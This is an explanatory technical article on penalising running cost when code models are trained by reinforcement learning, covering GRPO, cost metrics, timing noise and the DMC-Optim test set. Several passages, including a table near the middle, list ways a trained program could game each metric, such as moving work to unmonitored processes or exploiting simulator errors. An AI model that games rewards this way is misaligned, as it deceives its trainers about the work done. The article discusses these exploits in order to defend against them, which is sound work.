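# Penalising compute cost when code-writing AI agents are trained by reinforcement learning

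## Why code trained only to be correct stays slow

A code model is a large language model that writes computer programs from a description in ordinary language. Developers usually train it first to predict large amounts of text and code. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts programming tasks, and the trainer adjusts it according to how well the attempts score. The score nearly always comes from tests, and a program gets credit only if it passes them. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes passing tests as the dominant reward in recent practice.

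That score does not depend on how much time, memory or electricity the program uses when it runs. Penalising compute cost means adding a term that does, so that among correct programs, those that use less of these resources score higher. One step of ordinary training shows why this term is needed.

### One training step

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can give different programs on different tries. One complete attempt, from prompt to scored result, is called a rollout. In reinforcement learning, a rule that chooses actions is called a policy. Here the policy is the model, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs.

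Bay and Yearick (2026) describe the training loop in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The trainer gives the model the same prompt many times, an automatic checker grades each answer, and an update makes the rewarded answers more likely. For code, the checker runs each program in a sandbox (an isolated environment) on inputs whose correct outputs it already has. The reward is coarse, typically 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Ouyang and colleagues point out that code too garbled to parse gets the same zero as code that runs but fails every test. Running the tests also nearly doubled training time for two of their models.

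How strongly training reinforces an attempt depends on its advantage, which is how much better its reward was than expected. Passing therefore counts for more on a task that almost no attempts pass than on one that they all pass. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, instead uses the average reward of the group of attempts at the same prompt. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an attempt's advantage under GRPO depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group, so each prompt needs many attempts.

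If the model makes four attempts at a task and only the first two pass, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward gives advantages of +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the passing programs and lowers the probability of those in the failing ones, with each program's contribution weighted by its advantage. Training repeats this over thousands of tasks and uses no other signal.

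The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here that is 0.5, so the advantages become +1 and −1. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dropped the division in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, arguing that it gives extra weight to tasks that nearly every attempt passes or nearly every attempt fails. With or without the division, if all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Such zero-advantage groups are common. If each attempt passes with probability p, the probability that all G attempts in a group pass or all fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a model that passes 90% of the time and makes eight attempts, this probability is about 43%.

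### Two correct programs, one score

Two programs can check whether any number appears twice in a list of n numbers. The first compares each number with every number after it. The second goes through the list once, looking up each number in a record of the numbers already checked and then adding it to that record. If the list has no repeats, both programs must run to the end. The first then makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so its work grows with the square of n. The second makes one look-up and one entry per number, or 2n operations, so its work grows in proportion to n.

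| Numbers in the list | Quadratic program | Linear program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 20 | about 2 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 2,000 | about 250 |
| 1,000,000 | 499,999,500,000 | 2,000,000 | about 250,000 |

At a round figure of 100 million operations a second, a list of 1,000 numbers takes the quadratic program 5 milliseconds and the linear one 0.02 milliseconds. Nobody would notice. For a million numbers the times are about 83 minutes and a fiftieth of a second. (A look-up really costs more than a comparison, so the true ratios would be smaller, but a fixed factor of that kind soon disappears in the growth.)

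Both programs are correct, and on short test lists both finish immediately. In a group with two failed attempts, the rewards are again 1, 1, 0, 0. Each correct program gets an advantage of +0.5, so training reinforces the slow one as strongly as the fast one. If the model writes the quadratic version three times as often, that version gets three times as many positive updates, which may entrench it.

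The problem gets worse as the model improves. Suppose all four attempts now pass, three of them quadratic and one linear. Comparing them could teach the model to write faster code, but every reward is 1, so every advantage is zero. Now let the reward depend on speed, say 0.6 for a correct slow program and 1.0 for a correct fast one. The mean reward is then 0.7, so the linear program gets an advantage of +0.3 and each quadratic one gets −0.1. *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes that two programs can pass the same tests and differ greatly in runtime, and finds that most reinforcement learning for code still rewards only correctness.

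The size of the gap varies a good deal between studies. *ACECode* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which model-written code took 3 to 13 times as long as human code. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with correctness-only training, where the reward depends only on passing the tests. The model solved 43.5% of competition problems, but its program ranked in the faster half of human solutions on only 18.0% of all problems. *Green Code or Costly Code?* (Emami, Weigell and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap when it tested 11 open models on the 1,000 exercises of EffiBench, a benchmark of programming problems with highly rated human solutions. The models' first drafts took between 0.97 and 1.43 times as long as the human solutions. Newer models may be better, but those programs finished in between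 an eighth and a fifth of a second on average, and tests that short leave little room for differences like those in the table to appear.

There is also some evidence from production code. The trade publication LeadDev reported on a year-long study of 3.52 million code changes inside one large technology company, which linked AI-written C++ to 5 to 8% higher growth in compute and memory use. The report attributes this to the models' lack of context about the surrounding code. Rewarding speed on isolated exercises would not supply that context.

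### Running cost and working cost

The running cost discussed so far is the time, memory, energy or money that the finished program uses each time it runs. Writing the program also has a cost, especially when the writer is an agent, a code model that drafts, runs tests, reads the results and revises in a loop. This working cost consists of the tokens, tool calls, test runs and time used to write the program. The working cost W occurs once and the running cost C occurs on every run, so the total cost for N runs is W + N × C.

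An agent can often lower C by raising W, for example by trying several algorithms, measuring each one and thinking for longer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on N, and Emami and colleagues calculated how large N has to be. Each model revised its first draft five times, and before each revision it received a line-by-line profile of its program's time and memory use. The researchers measured the energy used to write the programs and the energy used to run them. The break-even number of runs is the writing energy divided by the energy saved when every valid program runs once. One set-up used 474,000 joules for writing, solved about 90 of the 1,000 problems and saved roughly 0.05 joules per run compared with the human solutions. Every program would therefore have to run about 105,000 times, or 474,000 / (90 × 0.05), to save as much energy as the writing used.

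In 38 of 44 set-ups, the revised programs used more energy than the human-written ones, so running them could never recover the energy spent producing them. The other six set-ups needed a median of about 210,000 runs to recover it, and three of those six solved fewer than 13% of the problems.

These numbers need some care, partly because the human solutions were a demanding standard. An earlier study by Coignion and colleagues instead measured savings against the model's own first draft. It found one very wasteful program whose energy per run fell from 318 joules to 2.6, which saved enough energy to offset its revision within 100 runs. The energy figures of Emami and colleagues also seem inconsistent with their timings: under one setting, the smallest model's programs took 0.95 times as long as the human ones but used more than seven times the energy. The exact break-even counts may therefore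 change, although the method of calculating them will not.

Reducing the energy used to write code can also make the code slower to run. When the same researchers halved the limit on output length from 2,048 tokens to 1,024, the energy used for writing fell by between 5 and 72% for every model. But programs written by one model, Nemotron-Nano, went from 1.02 to 2.51 times the runtime of human-written programs, and another model's success rate dropped from 25.4% to 9.0%. A designer who penalises only the compute used for writing, or only the compute used for running, should expect the other to increase and offset some of the saving. A slow program from a brief session is the better choice for a script that will run once, while a standard library routine that other programs call constantly can justify almost any amount of work.

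### How speed entered the reward

*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first well-known system of this type, did not reward speed. It trained a language model with rewards from unit tests, which are small checks on a program's behaviour: −1.0 for code that did not compile, −0.6 for a crash, −0.3 for a failed test and +1.0 for passing them all. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) rewarded speed directly. Its agent, AlphaDev, built short sorting routines one processor instruction at a time, and its reward combined correctness with latency, the time a routine takes. For routines without branches, the researchers used the number of instructions as a proxy for latency. With branches, a shorter routine was not always faster, so they timed the routines on real machines. The resulting routines were added to a standard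 C++ library and sorted sequences of five elements up to 70% faster, though the gain shrank to about 1.7% for sequences of more than 250,000 elements. However, AlphaDev learned each routine from scratch and was not a general code writer. In 2024, Yang and colleagues added runtime to the reward for code language models with ACECode, and Nichols and colleagues also trained on performance feedback. In ACECode, a program that passed its tests earned 0.5, plus up to 0.5 more depending on how its runtime compared with that of a reference solution, a known program for the same task. Across four models, 61 to 72% of the programs written after training ran faster than those the same model wrote before training. Typical runtime fell by only 0.5 to 10.9%, so most of the speedups must have been small.

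Anyone who builds such a reward today faces a series of problems, in roughly this order. The designer first chooses whether to penalise time, memory, energy or money, since reducing one does not always reduce the others. The tests then have to be large enough, and the timings steady enough, to distinguish a fast program from a slow one. The designer has to turn these measurements into a reward, usually with a correctness gate, a rule that rewards low resource use only in programs that pass the tests. The training method has to cope with good scores that are rarer and noisier than a plain pass or fail. Programs that run for minutes or hours need a different approach, because timing thousands of attempts at them is seldom practical. The reward also has to penalise the resources the agent uses while it works. Rewarding speed can also reward programs that only appear fast, so the designer has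 to guard against reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by exploiting how it is computed, without doing what it was meant to reward. Fixed checks stop the known tricks, and other methods have to catch the rest. Finally, the designer has to find out whether the trained model writes more efficient code on tasks that were not in its training.

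## Choosing which cost to charge for

Seconds, bytes, joules and dollars are all reasonable units for a program's running cost, but the trainer needs a number it can collect for thousands of attempts. Often that means using a cost proxy, a quantity measured in place of the real cost, such as instruction count in place of energy. A useful proxy is easy to collect, gives nearly the same number when the same program runs again, and is hard to lower without lowering the real cost. Most importantly, it should rank programs correctly. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so overstating every program's cost by 20% does little harm, but ranking two programs in the wrong order trains the model to write the worse one.

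### Wall-clock time and processor time

Wall-clock time is the real time that passes while a program runs, which is how long a user waits. It includes delays from memory, disk and network. It also includes delays caused by other work on the machine, so it varies between runs. Processor time adds up the time that each core (an independent computing unit in a processor) spends on the program, and leaves out most waiting. An operating system can measure both with almost no overhead.

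The two can rank programs differently. Suppose a serial program keeps one core busy for 10 seconds. A parallel version finishes in 3 seconds on eight cores, but coordination and duplicated work keep all eight busy throughout. Suppose also that the processor draws 10 watts whenever it is on, plus 10 watts for each busy core.

| Cost | Serial program | Parallel program | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
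| Wall-clock time | 10 s | 3 s | Parallel |
| Processor time | 1 × 10 = 10 core-seconds | 8 × 3 = 24 core-seconds | Serial |
| Energy, 10 W base power | 10 × 20 = 200 J | 3 × 90 = 270 J | Serial |
| Energy, 40 W base power | 10 × 50 = 500 J | 3 × 120 = 360 J | Parallel |

If these are the only two attempts in a group, the choice of cost decides which one training reinforces. The energy ranking even depends on the machine: with these numbers it flips when the base power passes 20 watts, because finishing early then saves more than the extra cores use. (That assumes the processor can switch off or do other work afterwards.)

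People who work in high-performance computing, the field of large scientific calculations, usually care about elapsed time. In *Performance-Aligned LLMs for Generating Fast HPC Code*, Nichols, Polasam and colleagues trained a model to reduce it, using a method they call reinforcement learning with performance feedback, or RLPF. (Jing and colleagues use the same abbreviation for a different method.) The reward came partly from measured runs and partly from a learned predictor. For programming-contest problems, which have tests, they ran each program. An incorrect program scored −1. A correct one scored the median runtime of existing submissions divided by its own runtime, minus 1, so a program twice as fast as the median scored +1.

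To train the model on code unlike contest code, the researchers had another language model write 10,000 synthetic samples. These had no recorded runtimes, so the reward came from a predictor, a language model trained on pairs of fast and slow programs. In 93% of held-out pairs, it gave the higher score to the program labelled faster. Those labels came from measured times for the contest pairs, but for the synthetic pairs they came from the model that wrote the programs, so the 93% is only partly a test against measured speed. The predictor also scores a program's text without running it, so the policy could learn a style that the predictor favours without gaining any speed. The reward on the synthetic problems included no correctness test.

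The final evaluation did use real runs. On serial scientific code, the expected speedup of a 6.7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.9 to 1.1 after supervised training on fast programs, then to 1.6 after reinforcement learning. The same stages raised it from 1.9 to 2.7 and then 4.5 on code for eight cores, and from 5.2 to 6.3 and then 14.8 on code for 512 communicating processes.

The reference solution for the parallel tasks was a serial program. If all eight cores stay busy, a speedup of 4.5 therefore takes about 8 / 4.5, or 1.8, times the reference's processor time. On 512 processes, the same calculation gives about 35 times. Training lowered these ratios from about 4 and 98. A forecaster with a deadline may gladly accept using 35 times the processor time, but a laboratory that shares its machine by the core-hour may not. The trained model also uses several threads by default, even for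 a dot product, and on a short list of numbers, starting the threads can take longer than the arithmetic.

### Instruction counts and simulated cycles

For a program that runs on one core, processor time is the product of three factors:

processor time = instructions × cycles per instruction × seconds per cycle

An instruction count keeps only the first factor. Processors have built-in counters for it, which the Linux tool perf can read, so collecting it adds little overhead to running the program. Its great advantage is that it hardly varies between runs. In *COFFE*, a benchmark for the speed of generated code, Peng, Wan and colleagues (2025) found that repeated counts had a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.005% of the mean, against 2.37 to 5.65% for execution time. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025) reports more variation in both but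 a similar contrast, 0.03% against 12%. Because counts are so stable, Feng, Xu and colleagues used them directly in a training reward in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*. They took the logarithm first, because a few very large counts would otherwise have made training unstable.

An instruction count leaves out the other two factors. A program with 1 billion instructions at 2 cycles each needs 2 billion cycles. One with 1.5 billion instructions at half a cycle each (modern cores can complete several instructions per cycle) needs only 0.75 billion, yet an instruction-count reward would score the first program higher. Counts can mislead in this way when a program jumps around in memory and the core has to wait for data. They can also mislead for arithmetic. Compilers often replace a slow division with a multiplication and a shift, which adds instructions but saves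 time, and a model rewarded for low counts would learn to undo that. This is why AlphaDev timed the routines that contained branches.

A program's instruction count is nearly the same on a busy machine as on an idle one, but it changes when the same source code is compiled for a different type of processor. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints* calls instruction counts platform-agnostic, which is therefore true only within limits.

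A simulator can account for the missing factors. The widely used simulator gem5 runs a program on a modelled processor and counts the clock ticks it would take. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) used these ticks as the cost when training a model to speed up C++ programs. The same program gets the same tick count on any machine under any load, so noise cannot be mistaken for a speedup.

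Simulating programs in gem5 makes evaluation slow. Ramasubramanian and colleagues found that evaluating the programs cost more than generating them, even though they compiled identical programs only once and stopped any program that used more than three times the original's ticks. They also dropped test cases on which the original needed more than 14 billion ticks, which is 14 milliseconds of simulated time at gem5's default of a trillion ticks per second.

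A simulator's measurements can be repeatable but wrong. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints* warns that gem5 does not necessarily reflect physical performance, and a model could learn tricks that are fast only in the simulator. Careful tuning can reduce the error. In *BOOMerang* (2026), AI agents spent two days and about $1,560 of model usage adjusting a gem5 model to match one processor design, the BOOM core. The tuned model's instructions per cycle were within 3% on average of those from a far more detailed simulation of that design, and within 4% on workloads held out from the tuning. But that comparison used an idealised, fast main memory, and waiting for memory is one of the main things an instruction count leaves out. A simulator in its standard configuration has also not been tuned this way for the machine that will eventually run the code.

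### Peak memory

Peak memory is the most memory a program holds at any moment. It determines whether the program fits on a device and how many copies fit on a server. It does not measure time, and programs that use less memory often take longer to run. In the earlier example of two programs that look for repeated numbers, the quadratic one needs almost no extra memory, while the linear one's record takes up at least 8 megabytes for a million 8-byte numbers. A reward based only on low memory use would therefore favour the quadratic program, even though it is far slower.

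Dou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe-Code*, avoid this by rewarding the two costs at different stages. One model, the planner, writes an outline of the algorithm, and another, the coder, turns it into a program. The planner's reward includes an estimate of how fast the running time grows with the input. The coder's reward includes memory, but only for programs that pass every test:

memory reward = exp(−|M − M_min|)

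M is the program's memory use, and M_min is the lowest memory use among the passing programs in the group. The program that uses the least memory gets 1, and the others get less the more memory they use. The coder's total reward is its test score plus a fixed weight times this term. Dou and colleagues report higher accuracy, shorter running time and lower memory use.

The formula has no built-in scale, so the score depends heavily on the unit of memory. If the best program uses 20 megabytes and another uses 25, the second scores exp(−5), or about 0.007, when memory is measured in megabytes, but 0.995 when it is measured in gigabytes. Dividing the difference by M_min would remove this problem. The target also depends on the group, so if every passing program is wasteful, the least wasteful still gets the full score.

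Memory use is easy to measure and usually steady, although automatic memory management adds some variation and a tool that samples at intervals can miss a short peak. A program can avoid the penalty by moving its data to a file or to another process that the tool does not monitor. On many tasks, solutions also differ too little in memory use for a reward to distinguish them. Nichols and colleagues found almost no difference in memory use between the code from their models, because most of their test functions received memory that the calling program had already set aside. A memory reward there would have produced zero-advantage groups.

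### Operations per second

Scientific programmers often quote a program's speed in GFLOPS, or billions of arithmetic operations per second on decimal numbers. Hardware has a known maximum speed, so they can compare the two to see how much of the machine's capacity the program leaves unused.

*Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mikasa, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) used measured speed, in GFLOPS, as the reward for training Qwen2.5 Coder 14B, an open code model, with GRPO. The task was to multiply two 256 by 256 matrices. The model wrote 64 programs for each prompt, and a supercomputer with 40 cores per node compiled them and ran each one once to warm up, then three more times to get an average. The reward for a correct program was its average GFLOPS. Failures received between −10, for a wrong result, and −100, for unusable code or a call to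 a ready-made matrix library. A second experiment limited which optimisation techniques were allowed at each stage, and the reward was a program's GFLOPS as a percentage of the best in its group.

To separate the effect of learning from that of search, the researchers repeated the second experiment without updating the model. With compiler optimisation off, the best program reached 57 GFLOPS without learning and 127 with it. With basic optimisation the figures were 474 and 549, and with aggressive optimisation 392 and 463. The highest figure, 549, is 20.4% of the hardware's theoretical peak. Learning helped at every setting, but with compiler optimisation on, search with the untrained model reached most of the same speed. These figures cover only the best programs, and the researchers leave the variation between training runs to later work.

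Multiplying two 256 × 256 matrices in the standard way takes 2 × 256³, or about 33.6 million, operations, so 549 GFLOPS corresponds to 61 microseconds. When the number of operations is fixed, GFLOPS is inversely proportional to wall-clock time and has the same weakness, because neither measure penalises a program for using all 40 cores. If the trainer instead calculated GFLOPS from the operations a program actually performs, useless arithmetic could raise the score, and a better algorithm that needs fewer operations could lower it.

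The programs were also specialised to the one matrix size used in training. Many omitted checks needed for other sizes. The fastest did not divide the matrices into blocks, a standard technique for large matrices, because these were small enough to fit in the processor's cache. Jing and colleagues object more broadly that raw GFLOPS or speedups are hard to compare between tasks with different runtimes and room for improvement. This hardly matters for a single kernel, but a general code model would need a separate reference for each task.

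### Energy

Energy is average power multiplied by time. A faster program saves energy unless it draws enough extra power to cancel the gain, as the parallel program did at the lower base power. How often that happens is unclear. In a systematic review, *Energy-Efficient Code Generation Using Large Language Models*, Ali, Danish and colleagues (2026) warn that a shorter running time need not mean lower energy use. Coignion and colleagues, whom Emami and colleagues cite, found only a weak correlation between performance gains and energy savings. Nichols and colleagues' performance training lowered average energy use on serial tasks by about 6%, from 1.35 to 1.27 milliwatt-hours, which they attribute to shorter runtimes. They had to measure energy on a separate machine because most production supercomputers disable the energy counters for security reasons.

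Access is one of several obstacles to measuring energy. The counters cover certain components, such as the processor, and include the energy those components use for other work. Rajput and Sharma (2026) note in *CodeGreen* that existing tools trade accuracy against overhead and tend to work only with particular hardware or languages. Their tool reads the sensors in a separate process, so the program only has to record lightweight time stamps. That makes measurement easier, but the readings still vary from run to run. Few of the studies reviewed by Ali and colleagues used external meters.

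In *Beyond the Need for Speed*, the same two researchers (Rajput and Sharma, 2026) later replaced meters for training with a deterministic simulation of the hardware, which gives the same program the same energy figure every time. They used the simulator to build Green Tea, a collection of 3.5 million evaluations covering 1,474 C++ problems. They first fine-tuned a code model on pairs of programs that differed in energy use, then trained it further with GRPO, using the simulator to score its new attempts.

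They judged the result with a new metric, the Correctness-Adjusted Reduction in Energy Total (CARET), which penalises a model for saving energy at the expense of working code. A model could improve an average taken only over passing programs by failing the problems on which it writes wasteful ones. On 143 held-out problems, the trained model achieved a CARET of 12.63%, nearly three times the gain from fine-tuning alone, and 58.4% of its valid outputs used less energy than the human expert's program.

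The study also tested a common shortcut, instructions per cycle (IPC), which measures how busy a core is. IPC misranked energy efficiency on 67.8% of the problems. It can misrank programs because it is a rate and doesn't measure total work. For example, a program that executes 8 billion instructions at 4 per cycle takes 2 billion cycles, while one that executes 1 billion at 1 per cycle takes 1 billion. IPC ranks the first program higher, even though it executes eight times as many instructions and takes twice as long. IPC's failure does not show that instruction counts or running times would misrank energy as often, so it does not justify Rajput and Sharma's conclusion that direct energy simulation is an absolute necessity.

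These results also depend on the simulator, which supplied both the training reward and the energy figures used to judge IPC. Simulating energy takes one more modelling step than simulating cycles, because the processor's activity has to be converted into power. *ArchPower* (2025), a dataset for power modelling, describes the classical tools for this step as quick but notoriously inaccurate. If the simulator underestimates the energy used by some kind of operation, GRPO will push the model towards that operation. A convincing test would measure the energy used by the trained model's programs and the human ones on physical machines. Noise would matter less in this test because each program could run many times.

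The simulation also takes a lot of computing time. Reproducing the work would take 263,000 processor-hours, or 30 years on a single core. If nearly all of that went into the 3.5 million evaluations, each took about four and a half minutes. The released dataset saves other researchers from repeating the simulations for existing programs, but every new attempt in GRPO still needs its own simulation.

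### Money

A cost in money is the sum of measured quantities multiplied by their prices, so calculating it requires at least one of the measurements above. The prices settle trade-offs between those measurements. For example, a cloud service that bills for memory multiplied by time charges the same for 1 gigabyte over 10 seconds as for 4 gigabytes over 2.5 seconds. Using money also puts the cost of running the code in the same unit as the cost of the agent's tokens and tool calls.

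Which program is cheaper then depends on the contract. A customer who rents a whole eight-core machine by the second pays for 10 seconds with the serial program in the earlier table and 3 seconds with the parallel one. The serial program is cheaper if billing is by the core-second, because it uses 10 core-seconds and the parallel one uses 24. Prices change, so a trainer should fix a price list for the whole run. The trainer should also use unrounded amounts, because a minimum charge can hide real savings. A program can lower its bill by passing work to a service that the price list leaves out.

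### The candidates compared

For programs that run on one core, instruction count is probably the best default during training, because it is easy to measure and varies little enough between runs to reveal small differences. The designer should then time a sample of the programs on real hardware, especially where memory access matters. For parallel programs, wall-clock time makes sense if the number of cores is fixed and the user has paid for all of them, and processor time makes sense if other jobs could use the cores. Simulating energy use is worth the effort mainly when energy is the real goal and someone can check the simulator against a meter. Recording several of these measures while basing the reward on only one is also a useful safeguard that takes little effort, since a saving that appears in only one measure deserves a closer look.

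| Cost | What it captures | What it misses | Repeatability | Cost to collect | How a program can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | The user's wait | Number of cores in use | Poor on a busy machine | Low | Take more cores |
| Processor time | Total work by all cores | Most waiting; work on other devices | Moderate | Low | Move work to a GPU or an unmonitored process |
| Instruction count | Amount of work executed | Slow instructions, waits for memory | Very high | Low | Use fewer but slower instructions |
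| Simulated cycles | Work and delays on a modelled processor | Differences from the real machine | Exact if deterministic | High | Exploit errors in the model |
| Peak memory | Whether the program fits | Time and energy | Usually high | Low | Move data to files or other processes |
| Operations per second | Use of the hardware's capacity | Whether the operations were needed | As for wall-clock time | Low | Add useless operations, if the trainer counts those performed |
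| Energy, measured | Electricity used by the metered parts | Unmetered parts | Variable | Moderate; needs access to sensors | Move work to unmetered parts |
| Energy, simulated | Estimated electricity use | Errors in the power model | Exact if deterministic | Very high | Favour operations the model undercharges |
| Money | The bill, with trade-offs priced | Anything without a price | As good as its inputs, at fixed prices | Low once the inputs exist | Use unpriced services |

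## Building tests and timings that separate fast programs from slow ones

Whichever measure of compute cost the designer chooses, the tests must make each program do enough work for that cost to be measurable. Ordinary tests rarely do, because they are designed to catch wrong answers. Chambon and colleagues, for example, trained on a thousand problems from DeepMind Code Contests (DMC), a collection of about 12,000 programming-competition problems. On those thousand problems, correct human programs took an average of 0.088 seconds per original test, and 95% of the tests finished within 0.145 seconds. The tests typically had only 18 to 31 characters of input and output combined. On a typical problem, even the slowest tests took only about 2% longer than the median one, so most of each measurement was probably the fixed time needed to start a Python program.

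### Short tests and noisy clocks

Chambon and colleagues split timing noise into two parts:

measured time = true time × (1 + proportional error) + fixed error

Some timing error is proportional to the running time, such as the error caused by a processor slowing down. Fixed error comes from delays, such as waiting for the operating system to start the program, that are about the same however long the program runs. A fixed error of 30 milliseconds is about a third of the running time of an 88-millisecond test but only 1% of that of a 3-second test.

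Suppose two correct programs take 80 and 100 milliseconds, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds. The difference between two measurements then has a standard deviation of 30 × √2, or about 42 milliseconds. The true gap of 20 milliseconds is less than half of that, so one run of each program puts them in the wrong order 32% of the time. Averaging n runs of each program divides that standard deviation by √n, and using a larger input widens the gap.

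| Runs of each program | Input | True gap | Wrong order | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 20 ms | 32% | 0.18 s |
| 5 | Original | 20 ms | 15% | 0.9 s |
| 25 | Original | 20 ms | 0.9% | 4.5 s |
| 1 | Five times the work | 100 ms | 0.9% | 0.9 s |

When timing noise is fixed, a test that runs five times as long can make the gap between two programs' times five times as wide. This separates them as well as 25 repeats of the original test would, in a fifth of the total running time. If one program is quadratic and the other linear, the gap widens even faster as the input grows. Noise proportional to running time grows along with the gap, so only more runs, or a difference in how the two programs scale, will help.

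Comparing a whole group of attempts makes the problem worse. If 16 attempts at a task are all the same program, and each runs once with the noise above, the lowest measurement will average about 53 milliseconds below the true time. GRPO would reinforce that attempt purely because of noise.

*Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that timing noise can look like a speedup. Shypula and colleagues used Hyperfine, a tool made for precise timing, on 500 pairs of identical programs, so every speedup should have been 1. The average was 1.12, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91. (Chambon and colleagues quote the 1.91 without mentioning that it describes only the top 5%.) Averaging ratios causes some of the excess in the average. If noise doubles the first program's time in one pair and the second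 program's time in another, the speedups are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. Averaging the logarithms of the speedups avoids this bias. Shypula and colleagues avoided the noise altogether by switching to a deterministic simulator.

How the trainer combines the timings also matters. Chambon and colleagues simulated pairs of programs in which one was 20% faster on average. With short tests and fixed noise of around 100 milliseconds, checking which program finished every test within a time limit picked the faster one only about 55% of the time, even with the best possible limit, chosen afterwards. Counting the tests on which each program was faster worked better, because errors on different tests partly cancel. Both methods improved greatly when the tests were longer and there were more of them.

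### Building DMC-Optim

Chambon and colleagues therefore rebuilt the collection as DMC-Optim, which has one set of tests for correctness and another, with larger inputs, for speed. Fewer than a quarter of the original problems remained after cleaning, and about half of those could be used for timing.

| Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Raw collection | 12,275 |
| Remove overlaps with evaluation benchmarks and unclear problems | 11,468 |
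| Require both correct and incorrect Python solutions | 6,706 |
| Re-run the human solutions | 3,928 |
| Add new tests and filter | 3,061 |
| Require usable new tests of both kinds | 2,723 |
| Require enough spread in running times | 1,302 |

The researchers checked the tests mostly against human solutions. They used correct solutions to see whether a new test was valid, and incorrect ones to see whether the tests caught mistakes. They re-ran both kinds on the original tests and discarded any supposedly correct solution that failed.

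A language model then wrote short programs, called input generators, that produce test inputs. It saw the problem and one correct human solution but never supplied the expected answers. For each problem, the researchers sampled ten generators and ran each one 15 times, which gave up to 150 inputs. They ran up to ten human solutions on each batch of 15 and kept the batch only if at least two solutions agreed on every output. In one round they asked the model for edge cases and small inputs to test correctness, and in a second they asked for large inputs to test speed. The rounds produced 430,215 correctness tests and 352,740 speed tests.

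Two solutions can agree on a wrong answer, and a generated input can break the problem's own rules. So when a supposedly correct solution fails a new test, the fault may lie in the test, in the solution, or in a problem that allows several right answers. The researchers filtered all three:

1. They marked a correctness test for removal if more than 20% of the correct solutions ran out of time on it, or if more than 40% crashed or gave a wrong answer. For speed tests they tolerated timeouts in up to 90% of solutions, since a large input is supposed to expose slow programs. They also capped how many tests they would remove from any one problem.
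2. They dropped correct solutions that failed the remaining tests, and incorrect solutions that passed them.
3. They dropped a problem if fewer than five correct solutions remained, if it had lost more than a quarter of them, or if more than 5% of its incorrect solutions still passed.

In a sample of 257 problems, the new correctness tests cut the average share of incorrect solutions that passed the tests from 8.3% to 2.1%. Before filtering, they also cut the pass rate of correct solutions from almost 100% to 90%. On one problem, the new tests caught 26 wrong programs and rejected only three supposedly correct ones, all of which had bugs. On another, the inputs were so demanding that 88% of the correct solutions failed, mostly by running out of time.

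Strong correctness tests matter more when speed is rewarded, because a program can save time by skipping a difficult case. Feng and colleagues trained a model with inputs designed to reveal differences in efficiency. Its efficiency score on the Mercury benchmark rose from 76.9 to 79.2, but its pass rate fell from 90.7% to 87.5%. They found this trade-off was worst where tests covered too few cases. Their baseline figures may be unreliable, since they are identical for two different starting models, which looks like a copying error.

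The last filter in DMC-Optim checks whether a problem's speed tests cover a wide enough range of workloads. For each test, the researchers averaged the running times of the correct human solutions, which gave one number per test. They then calculated a robust coefficient of variation:

robust coefficient of variation = interquartile range / median

A problem passes if the interquartile range of its tests' average times, divided by their median, is at least 0.3. The interquartile range is the distance between the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. Five tests that average 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.16 and 0.30 seconds have an interquartile range of 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08 and a median of 0.10, so the result is 0.8 and the problem passes. With averages of 0.064, 0.065, 0.065, 0.066 and 0.900 seconds, the result is 0.001 / 0.065, or about 0.015, and the problem fails. The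 ordinary coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, would be above 1 for the second list because of its one slow test.

This formula measures variation between tests and ignores variation between human solutions. The researchers chose it because variation between solutions depends on which programs people happened to submit. But a problem can then pass merely because its tests differ in size, even if every sensible solution uses the same algorithm and runs at the same speed.

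In an intermediate version of the collection, 48.2% of problems passed with the new speed tests, compared with at most 3.8% with any category of original tests. The final collection has 1,302 problems, 1,000 for training and 302 for evaluation. On the training problems, the speed tests take 0.334 seconds on average, and 6.9% of them take more than a second (compared with 0.4% of the original tests). Their median is only 0.099 seconds, so most of the new information comes from a minority of long tests, and noise of tens of milliseconds still matters.

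A training experiment suggests that the filter is worthwhile. Chambon and colleagues rewarded correct programs for ranking among the fastest 30% of human solutions, using 1,000 training problems each time. The model's programs were both correct and that fast 16.1% of the time after training on problems that passed the filter, compared with 9.1% after training on problems that failed it. When the reward was only for passing the tests, the figures were 9.3% and 8.3%. The evaluation problems had all passed the filter, which may favour training on similar problems, but that advantage would apply under both rewards. Most of the drop from 16.1% to 9.1% therefore probably comes from the missing timing information.

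### Where the programs run

Even good tests can give bad timings on an unsuitable machine. Chambon and colleagues first used a local sandbox on the same machines that ran the model during training. To check whether its timings were consistent, they timed unchanged programs repeatedly and compared the results with those of human solutions. Each program received a percentile on each test, from 0 (fastest) to 100 (slowest), and its score was the average across all tests.

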